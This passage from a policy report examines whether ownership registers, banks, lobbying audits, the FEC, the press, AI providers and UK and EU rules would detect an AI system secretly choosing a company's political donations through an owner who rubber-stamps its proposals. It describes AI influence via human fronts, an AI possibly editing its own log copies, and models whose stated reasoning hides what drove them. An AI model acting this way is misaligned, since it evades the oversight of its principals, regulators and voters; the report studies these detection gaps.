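The critics seem to have the better argument for ordinary shell companies, because an investigator seldom knows in advance which company will matter. Their argument is weaker for an AI-controlled company whose real owner is openly disclosed, because the deleted report would not have mentioned the AI.

### The lawsuits

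On October 27, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued the Treasury and FinCEN in a federal court in Oregon. According to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, the states claim that Congress never authorized an exemption for more than 99.9 percent of the companies covered, that FinCEN did not adequately explain its change of position, and that the planned deletion breaks federal rules on keeping records. They want the court to cancel both rules and to stop the deletion while the case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the data.

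The claim about authority is serious. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law just because the law is ambiguous. A court would decide for itself whether a power to exempt some companies includes a power to exempt nearly all of them. Even if the Treasury wins, a later administration could bring back reporting, as a legal analysis on Mondaq points out, because the Act remains in force.

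Other challengers want the Act struck down. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, finding that Congress had the power to pass it and that it did not, on its face, violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general supported them in June 2026, arguing that regulating companies is traditionally the states' job. If the Supreme Court struck down the Act, there would be no reporting duty for the 20 states to restore.

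If the states won completely, the freight broker would have to report its owner and manager again. The report would still not name the AI, because the statute defines who counts as a beneficial owner and the lawsuit does not challenge that definition.

### Foreign companies and New York's LLC law

A company formed abroad must still report to FinCEN if it registers to do business in a U.S. state, unless another exemption applies. It reports only its non-American beneficial owners. If all its beneficial owners are American, it files a report about itself but names no owners.

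A foreign business can avoid even this by forming an American subsidiary and moving its U.S. operations there, as Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* points out. If a Canadian company owned the freight broker through an American LLC, neither would have to report to FinCEN, so the FEC would have one less way to discover that a foreign owner might be instructing the broker's AI.

New York's LLC Transparency Act applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States that register to do business in the state. Each must give the state the names of its beneficial owners or attest that it is exempt. The law's definitions are tied to those in the Corporate Transparency Act, so the beneficial owners reported would also be humans. A freight broker formed in Delaware or New York would not have to file anything under it.

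### What the bank must find out

The most important check left for American companies is FinCEN's customer due diligence rule, which applies to banks and some other financial institutions. When a company opens an account, the rule in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires the bank to identify people under two tests:

- **Ownership:** each individual, "if any", who owns 25 percent or more of the company.
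- **Control:** one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive, treasurer or managing member.

The freight broker would give the bank the names of its owner and its manager. The manager passes the control test because of her position, even if the AI makes every decision. A nominee hired as treasurer would also pass.

The words "if any" mean that a company can satisfy the ownership test without naming anyone, for example if five people own 20 percent each. On a plain reading, a zero-member LLC could satisfy it too. The LLC would still need to name one human for the control test, and a human would have to open the account and certify the information. Non-profits face only the control test, so a dark money group needs to name just one person.

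The bank must verify that the people named are who they say they are, usually from identity documents. It may accept the company's certification that they are its owner and manager, unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on this. If a bank employee learned that software chooses the broker's payments, the certification would probably remain reliable, because the owner would still own the company and the manager would still hold her office.

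Banks previously had to identify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened a new account. FinCEN relaxed that rule on February 13, 2026, and now lets banks limit this check to when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on its information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for another check. If the broker's owner handed the business to an AI in its third year and the company then opened a separate account for political spending, the bank might have no reason to ask about control again.

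Further changes are likely. Bisanz and colleagues write that the law requires FinCEN to revise the bank rule to reflect the narrower reporting rule, and that FinCEN has said it will return to that work. Meanwhile, banks will continue to rely on their own checks as the federal data disappears, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### What state formation filings record

"Very few" states or territories require information about who owns or controls the companies they create, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

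To form an ordinary Delaware LLC, someone files a certificate with the company's name, its registered office address, and the name and address of its registered agent, a person or business that accepts lawsuits and official mail for the company. The certificate does not have to name the members or the manager. The person who signs it may work for a company-formation service and know nothing about the business.

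Delaware LLCs must also give their registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact. That person can be an employee or an outside agent, and the public certificate does not include this information. Some states require annual reports that list a manager or officer. Such a report for the freight broker would name the human front.

A journalist who found the broker's name in a super PAC's report and looked it up in Delaware's records would therefore learn only who accepts the broker's mail. An AIC's certificate, however, would disclose its AI manager.

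### Why better records would not reveal the AI

Ownership rules work by exposing a person who wants to stay hidden. In the Navatek case, an accurate ownership report on the shell LLC would have had to name whoever controlled it, which would have led investigators toward Martin Kao.

The freight broker is different because its owner is not hiding. An investigator with a complete federal register, the bank's files and the state's records would find the owner, the manager and the registered agent, all real people in the roles they claim. The owner supplied the capital and receives the profits. The records would be accurate and complete, yet contain no sign that software chose the super PAC.

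The investigator could still use the names to find people to question. The manager might admit that she approves whatever the AI proposes, and the owner might not know that her company had made a political payment. But the investigator would first need some other reason to suspect the company, since its ownership records would look the same as those of a human-run business.

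## Where would anyone notice, and how well do those checks work?

An AI-controlled company that gave money and lobbied for a year would deal with many outsiders, including a formation agent, a bank, a lobbying firm and a super PAC. None of them has a legal duty to find out whether a human makes the company's decisions. Those most likely to know are the human front and the AI provider, the business that runs the model and may keep records of its output.

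### One company's year

Suppose the freight broker is a much larger business, Northfold Freight LLC, which earns $30 million a year. One woman owns and manages it. An AI system proposes every important decision, and she approves whatever it proposes. In an election year, the company takes these steps:

1. In January, the owner pays a formation agent to set up a Delaware LLC, moves her existing freight business into it and chooses to have it taxed as a corporation.
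2. In February, she opens its bank account.
3. In April, the company hires a lobbying firm for $20,000 a month to work on the trucking bill.
4. In early August, it sends $5 million to a super PAC that supports the bill's sponsor.
5. On October 15, the super PAC files a report that names Northfold as the donor.

If Northfold has no federal contracts and no foreign national took part in the decision to give, none of this is illegal. That makes detection harder, because most people who handle the company's papers and payments are looking for crimes.

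### The formation agent

A formation agent files a new company's papers for a fee. Northfold's agent would see the owner's name, her email address and her payment, and would have no reason to ask how the business makes decisions.

Many agents do not check who their customers are. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking each to form a company. They varied the emails at random, so that some came from an ordinary, low-risk customer while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the legal rules or offered extra money. They recorded what identification each agent requested, because international standards require that the authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner.

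Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. In the separate American sample, 41.5 percent of those who replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Hints of corruption made almost no difference to how often agents offered an anonymous company, but hints of terrorist financing cut the rate in the American sample from 11.1 to 5.7 percent of emails.

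The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report that 10 percent of emails produced an offer that required no identification, up from 8.7 percent, and that full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. They found no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules, but call their conclusions tentative because the pool of agents had changed.

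Some agents also supply human fronts. The World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022) describes a similar exercise in which 14 percent of active replies suggested a nominee arrangement that the customer had not requested.

Better identity checks would not expose Northfold's AI, because the owner is a real person using her own name. Some agents in the experiment offered companies to customers who did not exist, so they would also be unlikely to notice that software had written the owner's emails.

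### The bank

After checking who owns and manages Northfold, the bank monitors its payments. Federal rules require banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, which keeps the reports confidential. A $5 million transfer to a super PAC would look unusual in an account that mostly pays truckers, so the bank's software might flag it.

The employee who reviewed the alert would find a profitable customer, a lawful recipient and the owner's authorization. He might call the owner to make sure a thief had not sent the money. She could truthfully say she had approved the payment, and he would have no reason to ask whose idea it was.

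The same researchers have tested how banks respond to risky customers. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes how they set up 12 companies in places with different reputations for secrecy, corruption and terrorism, then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for the companies. Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and unanswered requests, but otherwise the risk made "almost no difference". The companies' stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, also made almost no difference.

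About a third of the replies that requested identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, so documents from any representative, including a human front, would have been enough. The experiment tested responses to inquiries from new customers, so it does not show how well banks monitor existing customers' payments.

### The lobbying firm

Northfold's lobbyists would probably learn more about how the company works than any other outsider, because they need instructions from it every week. Those instructions would arrive in long, precise emails about the bill. If the owner joined a call and could not explain an amendment demanded in her own emails, a lobbyist might suspect that someone or something else had written them.

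The lobbyist would have little reason to pursue this. Clients often leave details to their staff, and many now draft emails with AI. The firm's filings do not have to explain how a client reached its position, and the firm would be questioning a client that pays it $240,000 a year.

Every year the GAO, Congress's audit office, checks a random sample of lobbying filings, made up of about 100 quarterly reports and 160 reports of political contributions. It asks filers for supporting documents and compares the contributions with FEC records. The audits have regularly found that most filers can document what they reported, but a sizeable minority fail to list their lobbyists' past government jobs.

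If the GAO selected the firm's report on Northfold, the auditors would look for evidence of the fee, the issues and the lobbyists' names, all of which could be accurate. The GAO also samples only filed reports, so the audit doesn't cover companies that lobby without registering.

### The officials who receive the messages

Older experiments suggest that congressional staff often would not notice that software had written a letter. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to write hundreds of letters on six political issues. They sent about 35,000 emails to roughly 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random whether each legislator received human or AI writing. The two kinds of letter got replies at statistically indistinguishable rates on three issues, and the AI letters did only 2 percent worse on average on the other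 three.

Their study is out of date as a test of AI, since GPT-3 is several generations old. It also measured replies, not detection, and a legislator's office may send a standard answer even to a letter it suspects a machine wrote. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested detection directly. They had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and an AI at the same time and then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

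Officials have also failed to notice millions of fake messages. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly through marketing firms that attached real people's names to comments without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

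Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties. The Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies had known about the fraud. They were a little like an owner who approves a campaign without checking how it works.

The FCC case was discovered partly because people found their own names, or the names of dead relatives, on comments they had never written. Northfold's letters would carry the company's real name and its owner's genuine signature, so no one would find that their name had been misused.

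### The super PAC

The super PAC's treasurer must examine contributions for signs of illegality, but honest answers about Northfold's tax status, federal contracts and foreign involvement would not reveal the AI.

Fundraisers might learn more from talking to the company's owner than from reading a form. They pay close attention to anyone who can give $5 million, so they would probably want to meet her, and she might know very little about the candidate. But donors give for all sorts of reasons, and a super PAC has no duty to find out what they are. It also has a financial incentive not to embarrass her, since it could lose the donation.

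### The FEC

FEC staff would review the super PAC's October report and might write to its treasurer if an entry looked incomplete. They would have no reason to question an entry that correctly listed Northfold as a corporate donor.

The FEC cannot currently act on a complaint. The law requires at least four of its six commissioners to agree before it can open an investigation, impose a penalty or issue an advisory opinion. It has had fewer than four commissioners since May 1, 2025, according to *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026). The only two left are Shana Broussard, the FEC's chair, and Dara Lindenbaum, both Democrats.

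CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) traces the loss of the quorum to a series of departures. One Republican commissioner left in January 2025 to work for Vice President JD Vance, and President Trump removed Weintraub weeks later. A second Republican resigned at the end of April and a third in October.

In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties. It has resolved none since. Its backlog rose from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Ninety-five pending cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays American press reports.

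FEC staff can still publish campaign finance reports, notify committees of possible violations, accept complaints and recommend whether the commissioners should pursue them. According to the FEC inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), staff can also continue investigations that the commissioners authorized earlier, but the FEC cannot refer new cases to other enforcement agencies. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without a referral.

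The lack of a quorum also prevents the FEC from clarifying the law on AI. In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer asked the FEC and two other agencies to press AI companies on how they keep chatbots from giving voters false information. Broussard replied that the agency could not proceed. Northfold's owner would likewise be unable to get an official opinion on whether software may choose her company's contributions.

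The law remains in force, and the FEC may enforce it once it regains a quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission*. An illegal contribution made in August 2026 could therefore lead to a penalty years later. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs the Campaign Legal Center, told CBS News that the sense that anything goes has encouraged more "boundary-pushing". He added that the agency rarely acted quickly on complaints even when it had all its commissioners.

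The FEC may soon regain a quorum. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, and the Senate Rules Committee approved them on December 1. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, wrote the next day that the full Senate still had to vote but was likely to confirm them. Their confirmation would give the FEC four commissioners, so every enforcement action would need the support of both Democrats and both Republicans.

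Even then, the agency would need about 20 months to clear the existing backlog at its earlier pace, if no new cases arrived. UA.News reports that the agency's staff has fallen from 356 in 2010 to 255, while the money raised for federal campaigns has grown from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion.

People who file complaints can also sue the FEC for failing to act, and if it ignores a court's order, they can sue the alleged violator directly. Two former Republican commissioners told the news site NOTUS that the lack of a quorum leads to more lawsuits, and one described the courts as a backstop. But anyone suing Northfold would still need a violation to sue over.

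### The press

Reporters are more likely than regulators to ask about Northfold, because they can investigate a payment that breaks no law. They also still have the data, because the FEC kept publishing reports through the 2026 campaign, although it took its electronic filing platform offline just before the election after an attempted hack (DiMolfetta, *FEC takes down electronic filing platform after attempted hack*, October 28, 2026).

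Northfold's $5 million gift would be about 0.7 percent of the corporate money Public Citizen counted for the 2026 midterms, and a reporter looking for new names among the largest donors would see it. State records would show that the company was only seven months old when it gave the money, which can be a sign of a straw donor.

A similar pattern exposed a donor in 2011. A company called W Spann LLC gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney about six weeks after it was formed, and dissolved within a few months. NBC News found no sign that it did any business. Within days of the report, Edward Conard, a former executive at Romney's old firm, Bain Capital, said the money was his.

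The same kind of reporting would probably clear Northfold. A journalist who suspected a hidden donor would find offices, customers and a long-established freight business whose profits easily covered the gift. The owner would confirm that she had approved it. The resulting story, that a freight company had backed the sponsor of a trucking bill, would be true and unsurprising. To find the AI, the journalist would have to ask how the owner had reached her decision, and probably wouldn't think to ask without a tip.

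### The owner and her staff

The tip could come from inside the company. A bookkeeper might see that the owner approved the $5 million transfer within seconds of receiving a long memo about it. An assistant might notice that the owner never changes the software's proposals.

Insiders often expose fraud. In a 2024 study of 1,921 workplace frauds, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43 percent, about three times as many as the next most common method. Roughly half of the tips came from employees. Those figures may not apply to Northfold, because fraud has a victim, and an employee who reports it can expect someone to act. Northfold's staff would be reporting that their employer relies heavily on software. An AI-run business may also have fewer employees to notice anything.

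Filing a complaint with the FEC would not be easy either. The person complaining must give her name, swear to the complaint before a notary, and describe a violation of the law, so an employee who was merely uneasy would do better to call a reporter.

The owner knows more than her staff, since only she can say whether she read the memo and weighed the choice herself. She may not want to say, because admitting that software chose a $5 million payment would embarrass her and might worry her customers.

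She may also sincerely believe that she made the decision. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch in no more than about a quarter of these trials, and many who missed it gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Giving away $5 million is a much bigger decision, so the owner might remember it better. But if she had read the AI's memo even once, she could repeat its reasons as her own without lying.

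Her account therefore depends on whether she understands her own role, whether she is willing to describe it, and whether anyone asks.

### The AI provider

If Northfold's AI runs on its provider's servers, the provider handles information that banks, lobbyists and regulators wouldn't normally see. This could include the owner's original instructions, the AI's comparison of possible recipients, the memo recommending the gift, and the message asking her to approve it.

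Providers search this material for misuse, mainly with automated systems that flag suspicious activity for staff to examine. They have found political operations this way. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a business selling political influence campaigns had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Anthropic could tell that Claude had written the posts and also decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

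The fake accounts gave Anthropic a clear reason to investigate. A real company making a lawful payment under its own name might not give an AI provider such a reason, depending on the provider's rules. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed its rules to focus on deceptive or disruptive political activity and the targeting of voters. On a plain reading, the AI's instructions to Northfold's lobbyists would have broken OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's.

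A provider that did object could close Northfold's account without having to tell anyone why, and no federal law appears to require AI providers to report their customers' political spending. Providers also have commercial and privacy reasons not to publish what a customer's software has done. Anthropic's report on the influence business did not name the business's clients.

The provider's records could matter more than its monitoring, if they still existed when someone asked for them. Under its standard developer terms in 2025, OpenAI could keep logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law required it. On that schedule, the provider would delete its record of Northfold's early August decision in September, before the public first saw the gift in the super PAC's October 15 report.

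Courts can order a company to keep logs. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. But someone has to bring a case before the logs are deleted, and a lawful payment gives nobody obvious grounds for one. Northfold might keep its own copies for longer, but its AI, which would not normally have access to the provider's records, might be able to edit those copies.

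Surviving logs could show that the AI picked the super PAC, the amount and the date, but they would be weaker evidence of why. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints to the answers and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that an AI's stated reasons may not fully account for its decision.

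The provider's logs also might not show what the owner did with the memo. Northfold's own approval system would have that evidence if it records when she opened and approved each document. Those times could help an investigator tell whether she reviewed the AI's proposals before approving them.

All of this assumes there is a provider. If Northfold ran an openly published model on its own computers, nobody outside the company would monitor the model or keep logs.

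### Which is more likely to expose the AI?

An inquiry is more likely to start with the owner than with the logs. She can reveal the AI's role in a single conversation, without a subpoena or technical knowledge, and a reporter can publish what she says even though the payment was lawful. But the logs are more likely to settle the inquiry, because she might exaggerate the AI's role to avoid blame for an unpopular gift or play it down to protect her reputation.

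The logs could resolve that doubt, but a reporter cannot demand them. Northfold or its provider would have to release them voluntarily or under legal compulsion. The FEC could seek them in an investigation, but to open one it would need the agreement of four commissioners and reason to believe that someone had broken election law. The owner's admission that she approves whatever the AI proposes would not provide that reason.

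## Would the answer differ outside the United States?

The answer would differ, at least for gifts to parties and candidates. Canada and France ban such gifts from all companies, so it makes no difference whether a human or an AI system controls the donor. The United Kingdom allows them. A bill now before its Parliament would test who owns and controls the donor, but the test would consider only humans. The European Union leaves most rules on donations to its member states and concentrates on disclosure. None of these jurisdictions appears to have a rule about software making a company's political decisions.

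### Canada and France: no company money for parties

The Canada Elections Act lets only citizens and permanent residents contribute to federal parties and candidates, and limits each person to C$1,775 per party for 2026. It has banned contributions from companies and trade unions since 2007. Canada has no equivalent of the American exception for LLCs that count as partnerships, so an AI that set up a hundred companies could not lawfully donate through any of them.

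In Canada, an AI-controlled company could try to donate through people instead of directly. The Canada Elections Act forbids individuals to contribute money that someone else gave them for that purpose, but companies have funded donations this way. In a 2016 agreement with Canada's elections commissioner, the engineering company SNC-Lavalin acknowledged that former executives had encouraged employees to make political donations, which the company then repaid. The donations totaled about C$118,000. An AI-controlled company that funded a Canadian party through a human front would break the law in the same way.

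Companies may still advertise. At Canada's 2025 federal election, a company that spent C$500 or more on regulated campaigning had to register as a "third party", name an officer with signing authority and attach its board's resolution approving the spending. A human front could supply the officer and the resolution. But the Act also limited each third party to about C$600,000 nationally during the election campaign. Canada's Supreme Court upheld such limits in *Harper v. Canada* (2004) because they stop the richest speakers from drowning out others. *Citizens United* rules out that argument in the United States. The Canadian limit would allow the freight broker's $200,000 but not a $5 million campaign.

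France has banned political donations by companies since 1995. Article L. 52-8 of its Electoral Code also stops companies from supplying candidates with goods or services below the usual price, so an AI-controlled company could not lend a campaign its software for free. Another article bans commercial advertising for election purposes in the press and audiovisual media for at least six months before a vote. A company therefore has much less room to campaign on its own in France than in Canada.

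Companies in both countries may fund think tanks. A think tank is not a permitted donor either, so it cannot pass the money to a party, but it can publish research that promotes policies the company wants.

Lobbying is also lawful in Canada and France, but their registration rules are harder to avoid than the American 20 percent test. Since January 2026, a Canadian company has had to register once its employees together spend eight hours on lobbying within four weeks. The freight broker's officer, who spent 60 hours in a quarter, would average about 18 hours every four weeks. In France, a company must register if one of its officers or employees initiates at least ten contacts with public officials in a year, so having software do the preparation would not help it avoid registering. Both rules depend on human activity, so emails that an AI sent in nobody's name might not count.

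### The British test for company donors

The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 lets a company donate to a British party if it is on the UK company register, was incorporated in the UK and carries on business there. The business does not have to be profitable, and the Act does not cap the size of the donation. A British freight broker run by an AI would qualify, because arranging freight counts as carrying on business.

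Unlike American law, British company law also requires shareholders to approve a company's political donations in advance if they exceed £5,000 in a year. But their resolution can cover parties in general and last up to four years, so a sole owner could sign one and leave the AI to choose the party, the amount and the date.

In-house lobbying is easier to hide in the UK than in the United States. The UK's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior officials for clients, so a company that lobbies for itself does not have to register.

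### What the 2026 bill would change

According to the UK government's *Political finance* (2026), the Representation of the People Bill would add three tests for company donors. A company would need to have had enough revenue to cover its donation, have its headquarters in the UK, and be majority owned or controlled by UK electors or by UK citizens who usually live there.

Under the bill as introduced, the revenue test covers the previous three years, so a company that gave £50,000 would need at least £50,000 in revenue over that period, according to the UK government's *Political Donations Overview* (2026). This would stop a newly formed shell company, but not a working business run by software. An AI that controlled two companies might also create revenue by having them invoice each other. Green MP Ellie Chowns told the committee examining the bill that companies can easily inflate their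 revenues, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard, in *Representation of the People Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026).

The control test relies on the public register of people with significant control, which lists anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. The government's guidance on the last category gives the example of someone whose recommendations the majority shareholders almost always follow. The freight broker's AI fits that description well, but the Companies Act limits the category to individuals. The register would list the owner, and if she were a UK elector, the company would pass the test.

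A company with no human controller might also pass. The government's outline applies the control test only "if there are any" people with significant control. In a June debate recorded in Hansard (2026), Lord Pack, a Liberal Democrat peer, pointed out that Donald Trump could divide a British company among his relatives so that each held too little to trigger the test. On a plain reading of the outline, a software-controlled company with no large shareholder would benefit from the same gap. It would have to state on the register that it had no person with significant control, but so must many ordinary companies with scattered shareholders.

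The test is stricter about corporate parents, since a company would fail if another company owned most of it. AICs set up as in Delaware's trial, where each belongs to a parent company, would therefore be ineligible in Britain for reasons unrelated to AI.

Once a donor had given £11,180, the party would also have to assess the risk that the money came from someone not allowed to donate. Samantha Dixon, the minister in charge of the bill in the Commons, said the aim was for recipients to understand "who is behind a donation", according to Hansard (2026). This comes closer to asking who controls the donor than anything an American super PAC must ask. But the risk assessment concerns forbidden sources of money, and a British company spending its own earnings is not one, regardless of who or what chose the party to fund. Ministers could later add to the list of risk factors through secondary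 legislation.

Supporters withdrew the proposal that would have mattered most to a human front. It would have required each company donor to nominate a director or partner personally responsible for the donation's legality, with up to three years in prison for a breach without reasonable excuse. The Conservatives thought it too burdensome for business, and Dixon argued that recipients should bear the responsibility. The proposal would have given a front a strong reason to check the money's source and the company's eligibility, but not to ask whether the decision to donate was really hers.

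AI appears in the papers for the bill as a means of hiding money. The UK government's *ECHR Memorandum for the Bill as Introduced in the House of Lords* quotes a review of foreign interference by Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, who warned that AI-assisted technologies could split cryptoassets into sums too small to declare. The bill would ban parties from accepting donations in cryptoassets.

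None of this is law yet, and the tests could still change. The government introduced the bill in February 2026, and the Commons passed it on September 2 (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026) reported on November 26 that the House of Lords would examine the political finance clauses in committee over the following weeks, and that the government had just proposed another 180 amendments.

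### Identity checks and shadow directors

Every British company must have at least one human director. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and people with significant control have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the company registry, or to an authorized agent, and existing ones had a year to do the same. An AI could not pass the check under an invented name without forged or stolen documents. A human front would pass easily, because the check confirms her identity but doesn't test whether she makes the company's decisions.

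British company law covers people who run a company without holding office. Under section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, a **shadow director** is a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director owes the company many of the duties of an ordinary director, and a court can disqualify them from running companies.

The courts have read the definition of a shadow director broadly. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v. Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that advice can count as directions or instructions, and that the directors need not have given up all their discretion. A director's approval of four hundred AI recommendations in a row would easily meet that standard if the adviser were human.

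An AI almost certainly cannot be a shadow director, because it is not a "person". In British statutes, "person" normally includes companies and other bodies as well as humans, but nothing suggests that it includes software. In *Thaler v. Comptroller-General* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law, and described it as a machine, not a person. No court appears to have considered whether an AI can be a shadow director.

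Someone behind the AI could still be a shadow director. If a founder wrote the instructions that the software applied, and the directors always did what the software proposed, a court could decide that they were accustomed to following the founder. A developer that sold the company a general-purpose model would be much less likely to qualify, since it would have given no directions about that company's business. If Delaware's bill passes, an AIC could probably be a shadow director of a British company whose board habitually followed its instructions, because an AIC is a legal person. Its AI manager could not be one.

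Identifying a shadow director would give the company, or a liquidator if the company failed, another person to sue, but it would not make a donation unlawful under the present rules. Under the bill, a founder with that much influence might also count as a person with significant control, and the company could lose its right to donate if he were foreign.

### The European Union's disclosure rules

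The EU has no common rule on company gifts to national parties. Germany allows them without a limit, while France bans them. The EU does have a common rule on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so it could cover an advertisement that praised a trucking bill without mentioning a candidate.

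Each political advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice gives more details, including how much the sponsor paid and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising businesses may not serve sponsors ultimately owned or controlled by people or companies from outside the EU, with an exception for foreign residents who are allowed to vote.

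The label comes closer to disclosing control than any American advertising rule does, but software is not an "entity" in the usual legal sense. If a German woman owned the freight broker, its advertisements would name the broker and perhaps her, and she could fill in the notice truthfully without mentioning AI.

The EU's Transparency Register is a better fit for AI-run lobbying because it registers organizations and has no minimum number of hours. It covers any company that tries to influence EU policy or legislation, including through public campaigns. Companies must register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with European commissioners. The broker would have to list its lobbying costs, the laws it sought to influence and the person in charge of its EU relations, who could be a human front. If the broker only emailed officials and never asked for a meeting, it might have little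 practical reason to register.

Ownership registers in the EU have become less open. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the public access to them, finding that the rule interfered too seriously with privacy. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to restore access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering. A beneficial owner must be a human, as under the American rules.

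From July 2027, a new EU regulation will require a company that cannot identify any beneficial owner to say so, explain why and list its senior managers. This could expose a company like Bayern's, which only software controls, because it would have to make that statement or lie. The freight broker would not have to make the statement because it has a human owner.

### What the rules cost ordinary firms

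Bans and spending limits are the only rules here that work without anyone finding out who controls a company, but they also restrict legitimate companies the most. France bars a legitimate haulier from donating just as it bars a shell company. Chowns, who wants Britain to adopt the French and Canadian approach, answers that the people behind a firm can still give as individuals. She puts companies' share of British political donations at about 22 percent. Dixon replied that taxpayers fund 60 percent of political campaigning in Canada, and that British voters would not welcome the same arrangement.

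A cap on donations would be a milder rule of the same kind. Two businessmen gave Reform UK £36 million each in 2026, according to Nation.Cymru's *Donations cap to be debated in wake of £72 million Reform gifts*, but attempts in the Commons to cap all donations failed after the government promised to study the idea. To restrain an AI that controlled many companies, a cap would have to count their gifts together, so someone would again have to find out who controlled them.

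Most owner-run firms pass Britain's control test, but some genuine ones fail it, such as a trading company that a British family owns through a holding company. The holding company might qualify to donate instead. The dispute over whether to test revenue or profit also concerns the effect on genuine firms. MHCLG's *Coverage of new political donation rules* (2026), from the ministry responsible for the bill, argues that a profit test would be unfair to a sound business that had spent its profits on a new warehouse. Vijay Rangarajan, the chief executive of the Electoral Commission, prefers profit because it shows that a company has made enough taxable money in the UK to afford its donation, according to Hansard (2026).

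The choice of test would matter a great deal to a freight broker, which pays most of its revenue to truckers. A broker with annual revenue of £30 million and annual after-tax profit of £300,000 could give a party up to £90 million under the revenue test, if it could raise the money. Under the two-year profit test that Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill* favors, the limit would be £600,000.

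The EU's disclosure rules for political advertising have had a large side effect, although such rules look less burdensome. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took effect, saying that its requirements were unworkable or too uncertain. As a result, every charity, small party and trade association lost two of the main places to run such advertisements, as did any AI-controlled company.

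## Could states take away the power to spend, or make AI control visible?

Montana and Hawaii have passed laws that deny companies the power to spend money on elections. If the laws survive, they will stop AI-controlled companies from spending on state races, and no one will have to prove that an AI controls a company. But the laws conflict with several Supreme Court decisions, and opponents have sued to block both. States would probably find a duty to declare who chose a political payment easier to defend in court, because it would restrict speech much less, though it would depend on human fronts telling the truth.

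### Powers that a state never granted

Tom Moore, who argued that corporate boards lack authority to spend on elections, also developed the theory behind the two laws. It runs as follows:

1. A company exists only because a state's law creates it, so it has only the powers that the state grants.
2. Most states grant those powers in very broad terms. Hawaii's statute gave a corporation the same powers as an individual to do whatever its business required.
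3. A state can rewrite the grant and leave out political spending.
4. A company that lacks the power to spend on politics cannot use a right to do so.

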